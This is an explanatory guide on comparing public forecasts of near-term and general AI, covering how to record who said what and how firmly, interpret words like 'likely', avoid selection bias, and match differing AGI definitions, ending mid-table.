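# How to compare public forecasts of near-term AI and turn them into checkable claims

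## Why forecasts about the same technology seem to disagree

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what it will change. A public forecast is any published prediction of this kind, with or without a probability. Company heads make them in essays and letters to governments, researchers make them in papers, and forecasting websites and survey panels collect them in large numbers. Many are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, though almost every forecaster defines it differently.

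The dates can be decades apart. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a standing question titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions showed a median answer of August 2028. (A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median of 2050 for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute uses LEAP to repeatedly survey experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

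The dates alone don't show that the LEAP experts expect AI to progress some twenty years more slowly than Metaculus users do. Each date is for a different event, the LEAP date has a condition that the other two lack, and different people would decide whether each event had happened.

### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has five parts. The target is the event or quantity being forecast, and the date is the time by which the forecaster expects it. The probability measures how sure the forecaster is. Conditions are whatever must hold for the forecast to apply; if one fails, nobody can score the forecast. Resolution criteria are the written rule for what evidence, from what source and by what date, settles the question.

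Few public forecasts have all five. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. Aidan McLau's prediction is nearly complete. He thought it "likely (p=.6)" that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. Taylor graded it simply as false. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" has a date and a loose probability but no rule for comparing an AI with a human. Taylor graded it "mostly false" and remarked that uneven capabilities made it hard to evaluate. Her list also includes a conditional forecast from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR wrote that if the trend of the past six years continues to the end of the decade, AI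 systems will be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. If the trend breaks in 2028, the forecast will not have been wrong, because it only covers the case where the trend continues.

Here are the three dated forecasts, taken apart in the same way:

| | Anthropic | Metaculus | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Systems that match Nobel laureates in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks | One system that passes four set tests | A system on sale that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
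| Date | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Median August 2028 | Median 2050 |
| Probability | None given | 50% by the median date | 80% before 2100 |
| Conditions | None stated | None | The 2050 median assumes that the event happens before 2100 |
| Who decides | Nobody named | The developers' demonstration or credible statement; in a dispute, three people vote | A majority of the LEAP panel |

The forecasts differ most in their targets. The four Metaculus tests include the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college-admission exam, and an old Atari game, while the LEAP definition covers accountants, lawyers, programmers and everyone else whose work is mainly mental. If a system passed the four tests in 2028 and none met the LEAP standard until 2050, both median forecasts would be exactly right.

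The 2050 date also assumes that the event happens this century. The median LEAP expert sees a one-in-five chance that it does not, so the year of even odds is somewhat later than 2050.

The forecasts differ in who decides whether AGI exists. Under the rules of an older version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a confident, credible statement from a system's developers can settle the question, and disputes go to the question's author and two AI experts. On LEAP, more than half of the panelists have to agree that AGI exists. Strictly speaking, then, the LEAP experts were forecasting when expert opinion would change, which could be years after the system is built.

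Anthropic's forecast has no number in the probability row, and its wording doesn't imply one. In its announcement, the company wrote that the systems "will" arrive, but in its full submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A reader who records this as "Anthropic: 2027" and compares it with two medians is treating the earliest plausible date as a median.

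Operationalising a broad claim means restating it as one or more questions that observation can answer. Taylor calls this "especially important" now that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes one reason for the term's decline (language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it). Some AI researchers object that AGI is not a single threshold. A system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning, and one that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains remain. Sarma and colleagues reply that "every task at expert level" remains a coherent definition however uneven the progress, but they concede that unevenness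 makes partial progress hard to interpret. They advise saying exactly what one is predicting and following several capabilities rather than one.

A question with checkable criteria is nearly always narrower than the claim it came from, and narrower criteria are easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those in surveys with broad definitions, and Metaculus's dates are in fact earlier than LEAP's.

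### Capability, deployment, transformation

Forecasts also differ in which stage of a technology they predict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability is reached when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that ability into widely used products or workflows, but before it has broad effects on society. Transformation starts when the ability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at significant scale.

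Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation. So in the RAND example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be correct.

If AGI arrives in 2030, both forecasts can be right only if the labour market takes fifteen years to show it. There have been longer lags. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will follow that schedule. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Someone who expects AGI to reshape employment within five years of its arrival has to reject one of the forecasts. Sorting the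 forecasts by stage therefore shifts the disagreement from when AGI will arrive to how long the lag will be.

The stages also matter when turning the economist's half of the example into a checkable claim. Suppose "major labour impact" means a US labour-force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) below 60 percent, against about 62 percent now. The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expect the rate to be 59.2 percent in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, largely for demographic reasons. The threshold would therefore count retirements as an effect of AI. A question about transformation needs a lower threshold or a comparison with what would have happened anyway.

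The stages explain little of the difference between the three dated forecasts, because all three are about capability or something close to it. The LEAP definition is a step closer to deployment. It requires the system to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, but it doesn't require wide use. Most of the apparent gap between 2028 and 2050 must therefore come from differences in how much the system has to be able to do, or from real disagreement, and the dates alone don't show how much comes from each.

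The same group of people can give different forecasts when a question is worded differently. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap in one passage by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and in another they list it as a framing effect, meaning that the phrasing of the question changed the answer. Both probably contribute. They also report that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. A ten-year difference between two surveys that used different wording is therefore weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

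### The disagreement that remains

Any disagreement that disappears once two forecasts share a target, date, conditions and judge is only apparent. Real disagreement remains when the forecasters give different probabilities for the same event. A rough test is whether they would take opposite sides of the same bet. By that test, the researcher and the economist in the RAND example might not really disagree.

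Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The best evidence for this comes from surveys that ask everyone the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's benchmark. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Different definitions can't explain this nine-year gap unless the groups read the question differently.

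Discussion does not reliably close such gaps either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Sarma and colleagues cite, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about risks from AI after months of structured discussion.

Karger and colleagues tried to identify what forecasters disagree about. They point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of how capable AI becomes and how far it spreads. They therefore asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public to forecast the same economic quantities first with no assumption about AI, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030, with each scenario described in detail. Respondents also gave the probability of each scenario. These answers let researchers split the variance in the forecasts into a part due to different views of AI progress and a part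 due to different views of how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

Experts disagreed mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and less about whether it would arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that most of the disagreement was about capabilities. The average economist gave a 61.4 percent probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet the median economist forecast annual growth of 2.5 percent, close to the recent rate. When the economists were asked to assume rapid progress, their pooled range for labour-force participation in 2050 ran from below 45 percent to nearly 65 percent. That range combines each person's own uncertainty with the differences between people. Forecasts differed more within each professional group than between groups.

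The result is tentative for two reasons. The final sample had 69 economists and 52 AI professionals, out of 4,866 experts contacted. The scenarios also specify what AI can do only up to 2030, so two respondents who accept the same scenario may still imagine very different AI in 2050. Some apparent disagreement over economic effects could therefore be disagreement over later capabilities.

People make very different forecasts from the same data. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to three cruxes, which are specific questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. The capability crux is whether more computing power and data will take present methods all the way to AGI or whether that needs a new approach. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores wouldn't settle the question. Better evidence would be whether much larger models can handle tasks unlike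 anything in their training. The diffusion crux is how fast capable AI would change the economy. An absence of visible effects in national statistics is equally consistent with AI spreading slowly and with AI resembling electricity in its early decades, with the gains still to come. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence from today's systems can settle this crux. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. The most direct evidence is the share of AI research that AI itself performs, but even a steep rise in that share is ambiguous, because the extra automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

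### The order of work

Real disagreement between forecasts becomes visible only once apparent disagreement is removed, so the first step in comparing them is to record what somebody said, when, and how firmly. The date matters because forecasts change quickly. At the end of August 2025 the median on the Metaculus question was April 2027, and eleven months later it had slipped by sixteen months. The next step is to convert the forecasts to the same definitions, dates and economic units, or to establish that this can't be done. Questions are worth writing only after this, because a question written straight from a headline will keep any mismatch the headline had. Choosing measures comes next, since even a well-written question needs a quantity that someone observes and publishes.

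Grading comes last, but the grading rule has to be set before the outcome is known, or the grader can adjust it to fit. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, no forecast of AGI had resolved, so no forecaster had a track record on it. Existing grades cover smaller claims with nearer dates.

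## Recording who said what, to whom, and how firmly

A summary that turns Anthropic's "could emerge" into "will emerge" changes the forecast, even if it gets the year right, so a useful record keeps the exact words. It also gives the speaker, the date and the audience, because people word the same expectation differently for podcast listeners, governments and investors.

### How different groups forecast

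The heads of AI companies mostly forecast capability, and they often name years. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The same month Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a longer timeline, "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that". Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, with a probability of "~100%". His forecast is the only one of the four that includes a numerical probability, but it is also the hardest to check. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these statements when it introduced its LEAP panel.

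Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year capable of working as a mid-level engineer. Six months later, he wrote in a public letter that superintelligence was "now in sight", but gave no date.

Sceptics can be just as bold. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that the current kind of language model had a shelf life of "probably three to five years". This doesn't contradict Zuckerberg, who forecast what AI would do within the year, not which design people would use several years later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, didn't think there was "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its projections. The newsletter writer thezvi replied in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he would bet against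 anyone offering odds that matched that attitude. Marcus's phrase is emphatic, but without odds readers can't tell whether he meant a one percent chance or a ten percent chance.

Researchers who forecast in papers tend to state a method and a condition, as METR did when it extended its six-year trend to 2030. If the forecast fails, a reader can see which assumption was wrong. Official institutions publish projections for people who plan budgets and careers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), projected that employment of software developers would grow 17.9 percent between 2023 and 2033. That forecast includes a number and a date, and readers can check it against a regular data series, but it gives no probability.

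Forecasting panels publish the most specific statements. The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and planned to survey its members monthly for three years. After three rounds, the institute reported that the panel's experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists were professors. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to match the US population.

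LEAP members give numerical forecasts of specific quantities for specific dates. For example, they forecast how much global private investment in AI the website Our World in Data will report for 2030. The median expert answered $260 billion, twice the 2024 figure. Members also explain their answers in writing, and the institute plans to repeat many questions to see how views change.

The LEAP experts expected much less progress than the company leaders. On average they gave a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69 percent of cases and lower in 26 percent.

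The experts disagreed widely. When asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. As in the survey by Karger and colleagues, profession explained little of the disagreement, so recording a statement under "economists" or "industry" is no substitute for naming the person who made it.

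### One company, several audiences

Anthropic's statements allow an unusually full comparison because the company has now addressed investors, under legal obligations, as well as the public. It published its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI's statements can't be compared this way because the company filed confidentially in June, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

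Anthropic's most sweeping forecast in the prospectus has no date. The company wrote that it believes AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with more impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, as quoted in KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). It was less firm about harm, writing that AI's economic value "may come with economic disruption" greater than that of earlier technologies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In May 2025 Amodei had given figures for such disruption: unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

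Anthropic's wording also varies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people driving each step. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, told reporters that this was "more likely than not" by the end of 2028, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, he and Marina Favaro called it "not inevitable" but warned that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A reader of the essay alone would not learn that Clark had just put the odds above even.

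Anthropic went further than "could come sooner" in its amended prospectus. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company told investors that it may soon reach a threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its own safety policy. It based this on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and added that no existing model had crossed the threshold.

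| Date | Setting | Audience | Claim | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Statement by Amodei | Public | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | "will" |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | Government | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "could" |
| May 2025 | Statement by Amodei | Public | Unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | "could" |
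| May 2026 | Interview with Clark | News readers | AI trains its own successor by the end of 2028 | "more likely than not" |
| June 2026 | Company essay | Public and institutions | Recursive self-improvement sooner than institutions are ready for | "could" |
| October 2026 | Prospectus | Investors | AI transforms every sector of the economy, no date | "will" |
| October 2026 | Prospectus | Investors | Economic disruption, no figure or date | "may" |

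The individuals in this table gave more figures and dates than the company did. In the prospectus, Anthropic writes that the benefits "will" come and the harms "may" come, wording a lawyer would probably recommend. US law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company has good reason to keep dates out of its forecasts and to list every danger it can think of. Anthropic devoted nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks. Long lists of risks are normal in such filings, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but the contents of this one were unusual.

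A document's audience also affects which risks it covers. Anthropic's IPO filing is mainly about dangers to investors and has little on dangers to everyone else, as Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Anthropic wrote in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but gave no probability. Its chief executive, Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

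### Do leaders forecast early dates to raise money?

Investors will pay more for shares in a company that is about to build AI that outperforms nearly every worker. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering. Even a warning can attract investors, since a product that might escape human control must at least be powerful. 凤凰网 noted that sceptics may dismiss the passage on self-improving models as promotion for the same reason.

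Defenders of the leaders reply that leaders know things outsiders don't. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported its June essay with internal data, including a figure showing that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges. Defenders also argue that someone who only wanted money would avoid warnings that invite regulation. In the same essay, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Critics can answer that a leading company might welcome rules that burden smaller competitors more.

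Salesmanship and inside knowledge would both make leaders' dates earlier than other people's, so early dates don't show which is at work. Forecasts by company staff are better evidence. If early dates came from inside knowledge, industry experts should expect faster progress than outsiders do, but LEAP found no such pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of expert groups on each suitable question. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the inside-knowledge explanation. It also counts against the simplest version of the argument that money biases forecasts, because many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Both conclusions are weak, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for the five leading companies, and a difference confined to those 20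 could disappear in the average.

A company's spending is evidence of whether it believes its own forecasts. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quoted. A company that privately expected progress to stall would be unlikely to sign them. But the contracts show confidence in demand for AI and don't commit Anthropic to any date for AGI. Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 is harder to interpret. He cited safety, and the delay postpones a large source of capital, but Saini and Wang reported that other companies had also put off their listings because of volatile markets.

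The timing of statements would be a sharper test of whether money or inside knowledge drives a leader's forecasts. Someone could collect every date a leader has predicted over several years and plot them on a timeline with funding rounds and the completion of new models. If the predicted dates get earlier before each funding round and later again afterwards, that supports the money explanation. If they change when a new model finishes training, inside knowledge is the better explanation. Forecasts made as sales talk should also miss repeatedly in the same direction, while those based on inside knowledge should be more accurate than outsiders' forecasts. A single forecast, such as Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, can't establish either pattern.

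Inside knowledge has limits. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus that it had in the past noticed large increases in the speed of its own research only after they happened. Selection may also explain some of the early dates, because people who believe that AGI is close are more likely to found a company to build it. They may have held that belief before they had any investors.

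Critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to develop an alternative to today's language models, so he also raises money on a forecast. Marcus has readers who expect him to be sceptical. A good test of both is whether they change their forecasts after results they had ruled out. Academics can lose standing more easily by raising a false alarm than by recognising a change late, which gives them a reason to forecast later dates, but those who study AI's dangers may find grants easier to get when the dangers look near.

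Panel members don't sell AI, and the institute intends to score their forecasts. Scoring works well as a discipline for questions about next year but poorly for questions about 2040, because a wrong answer won't hurt anyone's record for a long time. Superforecasters earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often right. Their scores on the early LEAP questions will be the first evidence of whether that habit serves them well on AI.

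A speaker's stake in a forecast is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. The record should therefore list any such stake in a separate field and leave the probability as the speaker gave it.

### Making an entry

Quotations should come from the recording, transcript or original document. A collection of quotations is useful for finding statements, but not for copying them. For example, the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's collection posted there, because a detection service rated it more than 50 percent likely to be the work of a language model. The quotations may all be accurate, but the record should be based on the interviews and posts they came from. If only a translation is available, the record should mark the wording as a paraphrase.

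A useful record includes the whole sentence, any question that prompted it, and the date the person spoke, which may be earlier than the publication date. The date matters because relative forecasts are counted from it. Hassabis's "five to 10 years," said in August 2025, means August 2030 to August 2035. A writer who repeats the phrase in 2027 without its date moves both ends of that range about two years later.

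The last step is to label the statement. Five labels cover most cases:

- **Prediction:** the speaker thinks that the event will happen, or gives a probability for it. Altman's remark about AGI in Trump's second term is one.
- **Goal:** the speaker intends to bring something about. On the day of the share listing Amodei promised that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The "will" is a promise.
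- **Warning:** the speaker describes a harm so that people will prevent it, and may think it unlikely.
- **Conditional:** the claim holds only if something else happens. Anthropic's statement about existential risk is both a warning and a conditional, because it applies if people misuse AI, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.
- **Possibility:** the speaker only says that something could or may happen.

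Numbers also need labels that show what they represent. According to Saini and Wang, in September 2026 Altman called even a 10 percent risk that AI causes human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". As worded, 10 percent is a level of risk he would refuse to accept, but a hasty reader could easily record it as his estimate.

The labels matter most when other people retell a forecast. Anthropic's June essay said self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Axios kept "could" in its headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), but opened the article by saying that AI soon "will be able to advance itself without human involvement". Axios also wrote that self-improvement may come "sooner than expected", which compares the date with people's expectations instead of institutions' readiness. Scientific American's headline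 kept "could" and mentioned unconvinced critics. The headline of a later 凤凰网 report described recursive self-improvement as "close at hand" (in translation), but the article reported that no model had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

Secondhand reports can also make requests sound firmer than they were. Fortune described the June essay as urging an industry-wide pause, while Scientific American described it as asking companies to be ready for a slowdown. Readers have to check the essay itself to know which description is right.

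Researchers also turn statements about what could happen into predictions. In one post, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported Amodei as saying that AI "could" raise unemployment to 10–20 percent, then called this his "prediction" and contrasted it with the LEAP experts' median forecast for white-collar jobs. A warning about what could happen and a median forecast can both be right, so the contrast overstates the disagreement.

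### What "likely" means

Many forecasters use words where they could give a number, and readers interpret those words very differently. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described the classic case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 percent, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

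Experiments have found the same problem even where an official definition exists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had defined "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. The volunteers' answers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the official numbers were, even when they could look up the definitions. Their answers were closer to the official numbers when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

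Official scales also define "likely" differently. It means at least 66 percent in the climate reports and 55 to 80 percent in US intelligence assessments. Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 to his "likely" forecast about the Millennium Prize, which fits the intelligence definition but is too low for the climate one.

The record should keep the speaker's own word for how likely an event is, and include a number only if the speaker gave one. If a later calculation needs a number for Altman's "probably", the recorder should use a range such as 55 to 85 percent, mark it as their own, and check whether the conclusion is the same at both ends. "Could" can't be turned into a range, because people use it both for events they consider almost certain and for events they consider very unlikely.

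### Which statements to include

A list of memorable quotations will mostly contain bold claims, because people remember and repeat those. Suppose a chief executive answers a question about AGI in 20 interviews in a year. The answer is "five to ten years" in 16 of them and "perhaps within two years" in the other 4. If news sites repeat each cautious answer once and each bold one ten times, a search will return 16 cautious reports and 40 bold ones. The bold answer makes up 71 percent of the search results but only 20 percent of the interviews.

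Summaries can also make the gap between AI company leaders and experts look wider and neater. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the leaders of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but its own list includes Hassabis, the most cautious leader on it, whose earliest date is August 2030.

The remedy is to set a rule for which statements to include before reading any of them. One workable rule is to search every long interview, essay, official submission and securities filing by the heads of five named companies over a set period, and record every statement about future AI, including vague answers and refusals to give a date. A statement counts once, however many outlets repeat it. A comparison between people should use each person's latest statement before a fixed day, so that those who talk constantly don't outweigh those who rarely do. The same rules should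 apply to critics and academics, because an interviewer who wants a lively quotation will pick a bold sceptic as readily as a bold executive.

No rule can recover what people chose not to say in public. LEAP partly avoids this problem by asking every member the same question, whether or not they would have raised it themselves.

### Extraction by language model

Reading every interview takes a long time, but a language model can do the first pass. For example, a simple prompt that jonnyspicer published on GitHub instructs the model to find statements about AI's future effects, restate each as a clear declarative sentence, and give the year when someone can evaluate it. If the text has no date, the model must use its "best judgment" to supply one. The output has exactly two fields, the prediction and the year, and the prompt lists an answer with a confidence field as invalid.

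A model that follows these instructions perfectly will still damage the record. It would turn Hassabis's remark into something like "AI with all human cognitive capabilities exists", with a single year, probably 2030 or 2035, and no "maybe". It would also turn Anthropic's "could emerge" into a flat prediction and add a date to the company's undated claim about transforming the economy. Leaving out vague predictions, as the prompt requires, makes the remaining ones easier to check but makes the speakers look more precise than they are.

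Forecasts about other people's opinions are also easy to record wrongly. The prompt's sample text, from 2021, imagines a 2023 in which almost half of the AI risk community thinks a point of no return will probably come by 2030. A model could extract "a point of no return by 2030" as the author's own forecast, when the author was forecasting what other people would believe.

A better prompt would ask for the exact quotation, the speaker, the type of statement, any condition, and any stated probability. It would also let the model leave a field empty. A text search can then catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the source.

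The prompt comes with no error rates, so anyone who uses it has to measure them, usually by having a person mark the forecasts in a sample of transcripts and comparing those with the model's. If the person finds 50 forecasts and the model returns 60, of which 42 match, the model's precision is 70 percent (42 of its 60 entries are real forecasts) and its recall is 84 percent (it found 42 of the 50). The eight missed forecasts are worth checking, because if most of them are hedged statements, the model is again biasing the sample towards bold claims.

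### A completed record

Here is an entry for Clark's forecast, based on Axios:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic |
| Date | Published 7 May 2026; Clark made the prediction that week |
| Setting and audience | Interview with a news outlet, for general readers |
| Exact words | "My prediction is by the end of 2028, it's more likely than not" |
| Target | An AI model fully trains its successor (Axios's summary) |
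| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | "More likely than not" in the quotation; "60%+" in Axios's summary |
| Conditions | None stated |
| Type and stage | Prediction; capability |
| Who decides | Nobody named |
| Speaker's interests | Co-founder of a company that raised money from investors the same month |
| Related statement | June 2026 essay, with Marina Favaro: self-improvement is "not inevitable" but "could come sooner" |

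The probability field has two entries because Clark's quoted words imply only a probability above 50 percent. The 60 percent figure should stay attributed to Axios until someone traces it to Clark's own words. Axios's summary of the target also doesn't specify whether the successor must be better than the model that trained it, or whether people may still choose the goals or approve the computing budget. The record should leave those details unspecified, because filling them in would attribute a new forecast to Clark.

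## Matching definitions of advanced AI

Clark's target, an AI model that fully trains its successor, is one of many milestones that people call advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues list eight kinds of definition, from systems that can do most economically valuable work to systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition affects policy advice as well as forecast dates. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

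Two forecasts can use the same name for different targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for example, has at least two definitions. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace's survey, uses it for the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared timeline forecasts, gives a median of 2040 for Müller and Bostrom's survey, and medians of 2060 and 2047 for AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023. Someone who plots all three under "HLMI" will conclude that experts moved their forecasts twenty years later over a decade, then thirteen years earlier in a single year. Part of the first change may only reflect AI Impacts'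 harder definition. Sarma and colleagues, in one passage, attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts' 2047 median.

### Taking a definition apart

Seven attributes are enough to compare most definitions: the range of tasks, the human standard, reliability, cost, physical work, the stage, and who decides.

Definitions of advanced AI can cover "every" task, "most" tasks or a short list of tests. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". The human standard can be a typical worker, a strong professional or the best in the world. LEAP's standard is a 90th-percentile professional as of 2025. Fixing the year keeps the standard from rising if professionals improve by using AI tools.

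Most definitions leave out reliability, which is how often a system succeeds at a task it can do. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks. This threshold sets how many kinds of task the system must handle, but doesn't limit how often it may fail at any one of them.

The definitions set very different cost limits. Suppose a person charges $100 for a piece of work. A machine that meets AI Impacts' definition must do it for less than $100, while LEAP's definition allows up to $500. OpenAI's definition has no limit, so a system that cost $10,000 would qualify. Including physical work in a definition can add years to a forecast, because it requires capable robots as well as capable software.

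Two sources can use the same term for different stages. Convergence Analysis uses "transformative AI" for a system capable of changing society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, even if it is still in a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that actually cause such a change. A laboratory prototype could therefore meet the first definition years before any system met the second.

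The last attribute is who decides whether an AI meets the definition. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters gave probabilities for the statement "Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists", so their forecasts depend partly on the philosopher's standards for AGI. According to Convergence Analysis, the median superforecaster put this at 21 percent by 2050 and the median AI expert at 46 percent.

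Forecasts of a judge's opinion are easy to misreport as probabilities. LEAP experts estimated that 23 percent of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030 as the closest match to reality, which is different from giving that scenario a 23 percent chance. An expert who thought the scenario had no chance, but expected 23 percent of the panel to choose it, would have given the same answer. After a critic pointed out the difference, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

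The table below compares seven targets on the seven attributes. One target, the "automated coder", is an AI that can do all the coding in a leading AI company's main project. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Target | Tasks | Human standard | Reliability | Cost limit | Physical work | Stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
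| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Human level or above | No figure | None | Unclear | Capability | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Work in most disciplines, alone for days or weeks | Nobel laureate | No figure | None | Only by controlling equipment digitally | Capability | Nobody named |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | "Human workers" | No figure | Less than human labour | Yes | Capability | Nobody named |
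| Automated coder | All coding in an AI project | The project's own coders | No figure | No figure | No | Capability | Nobody named |
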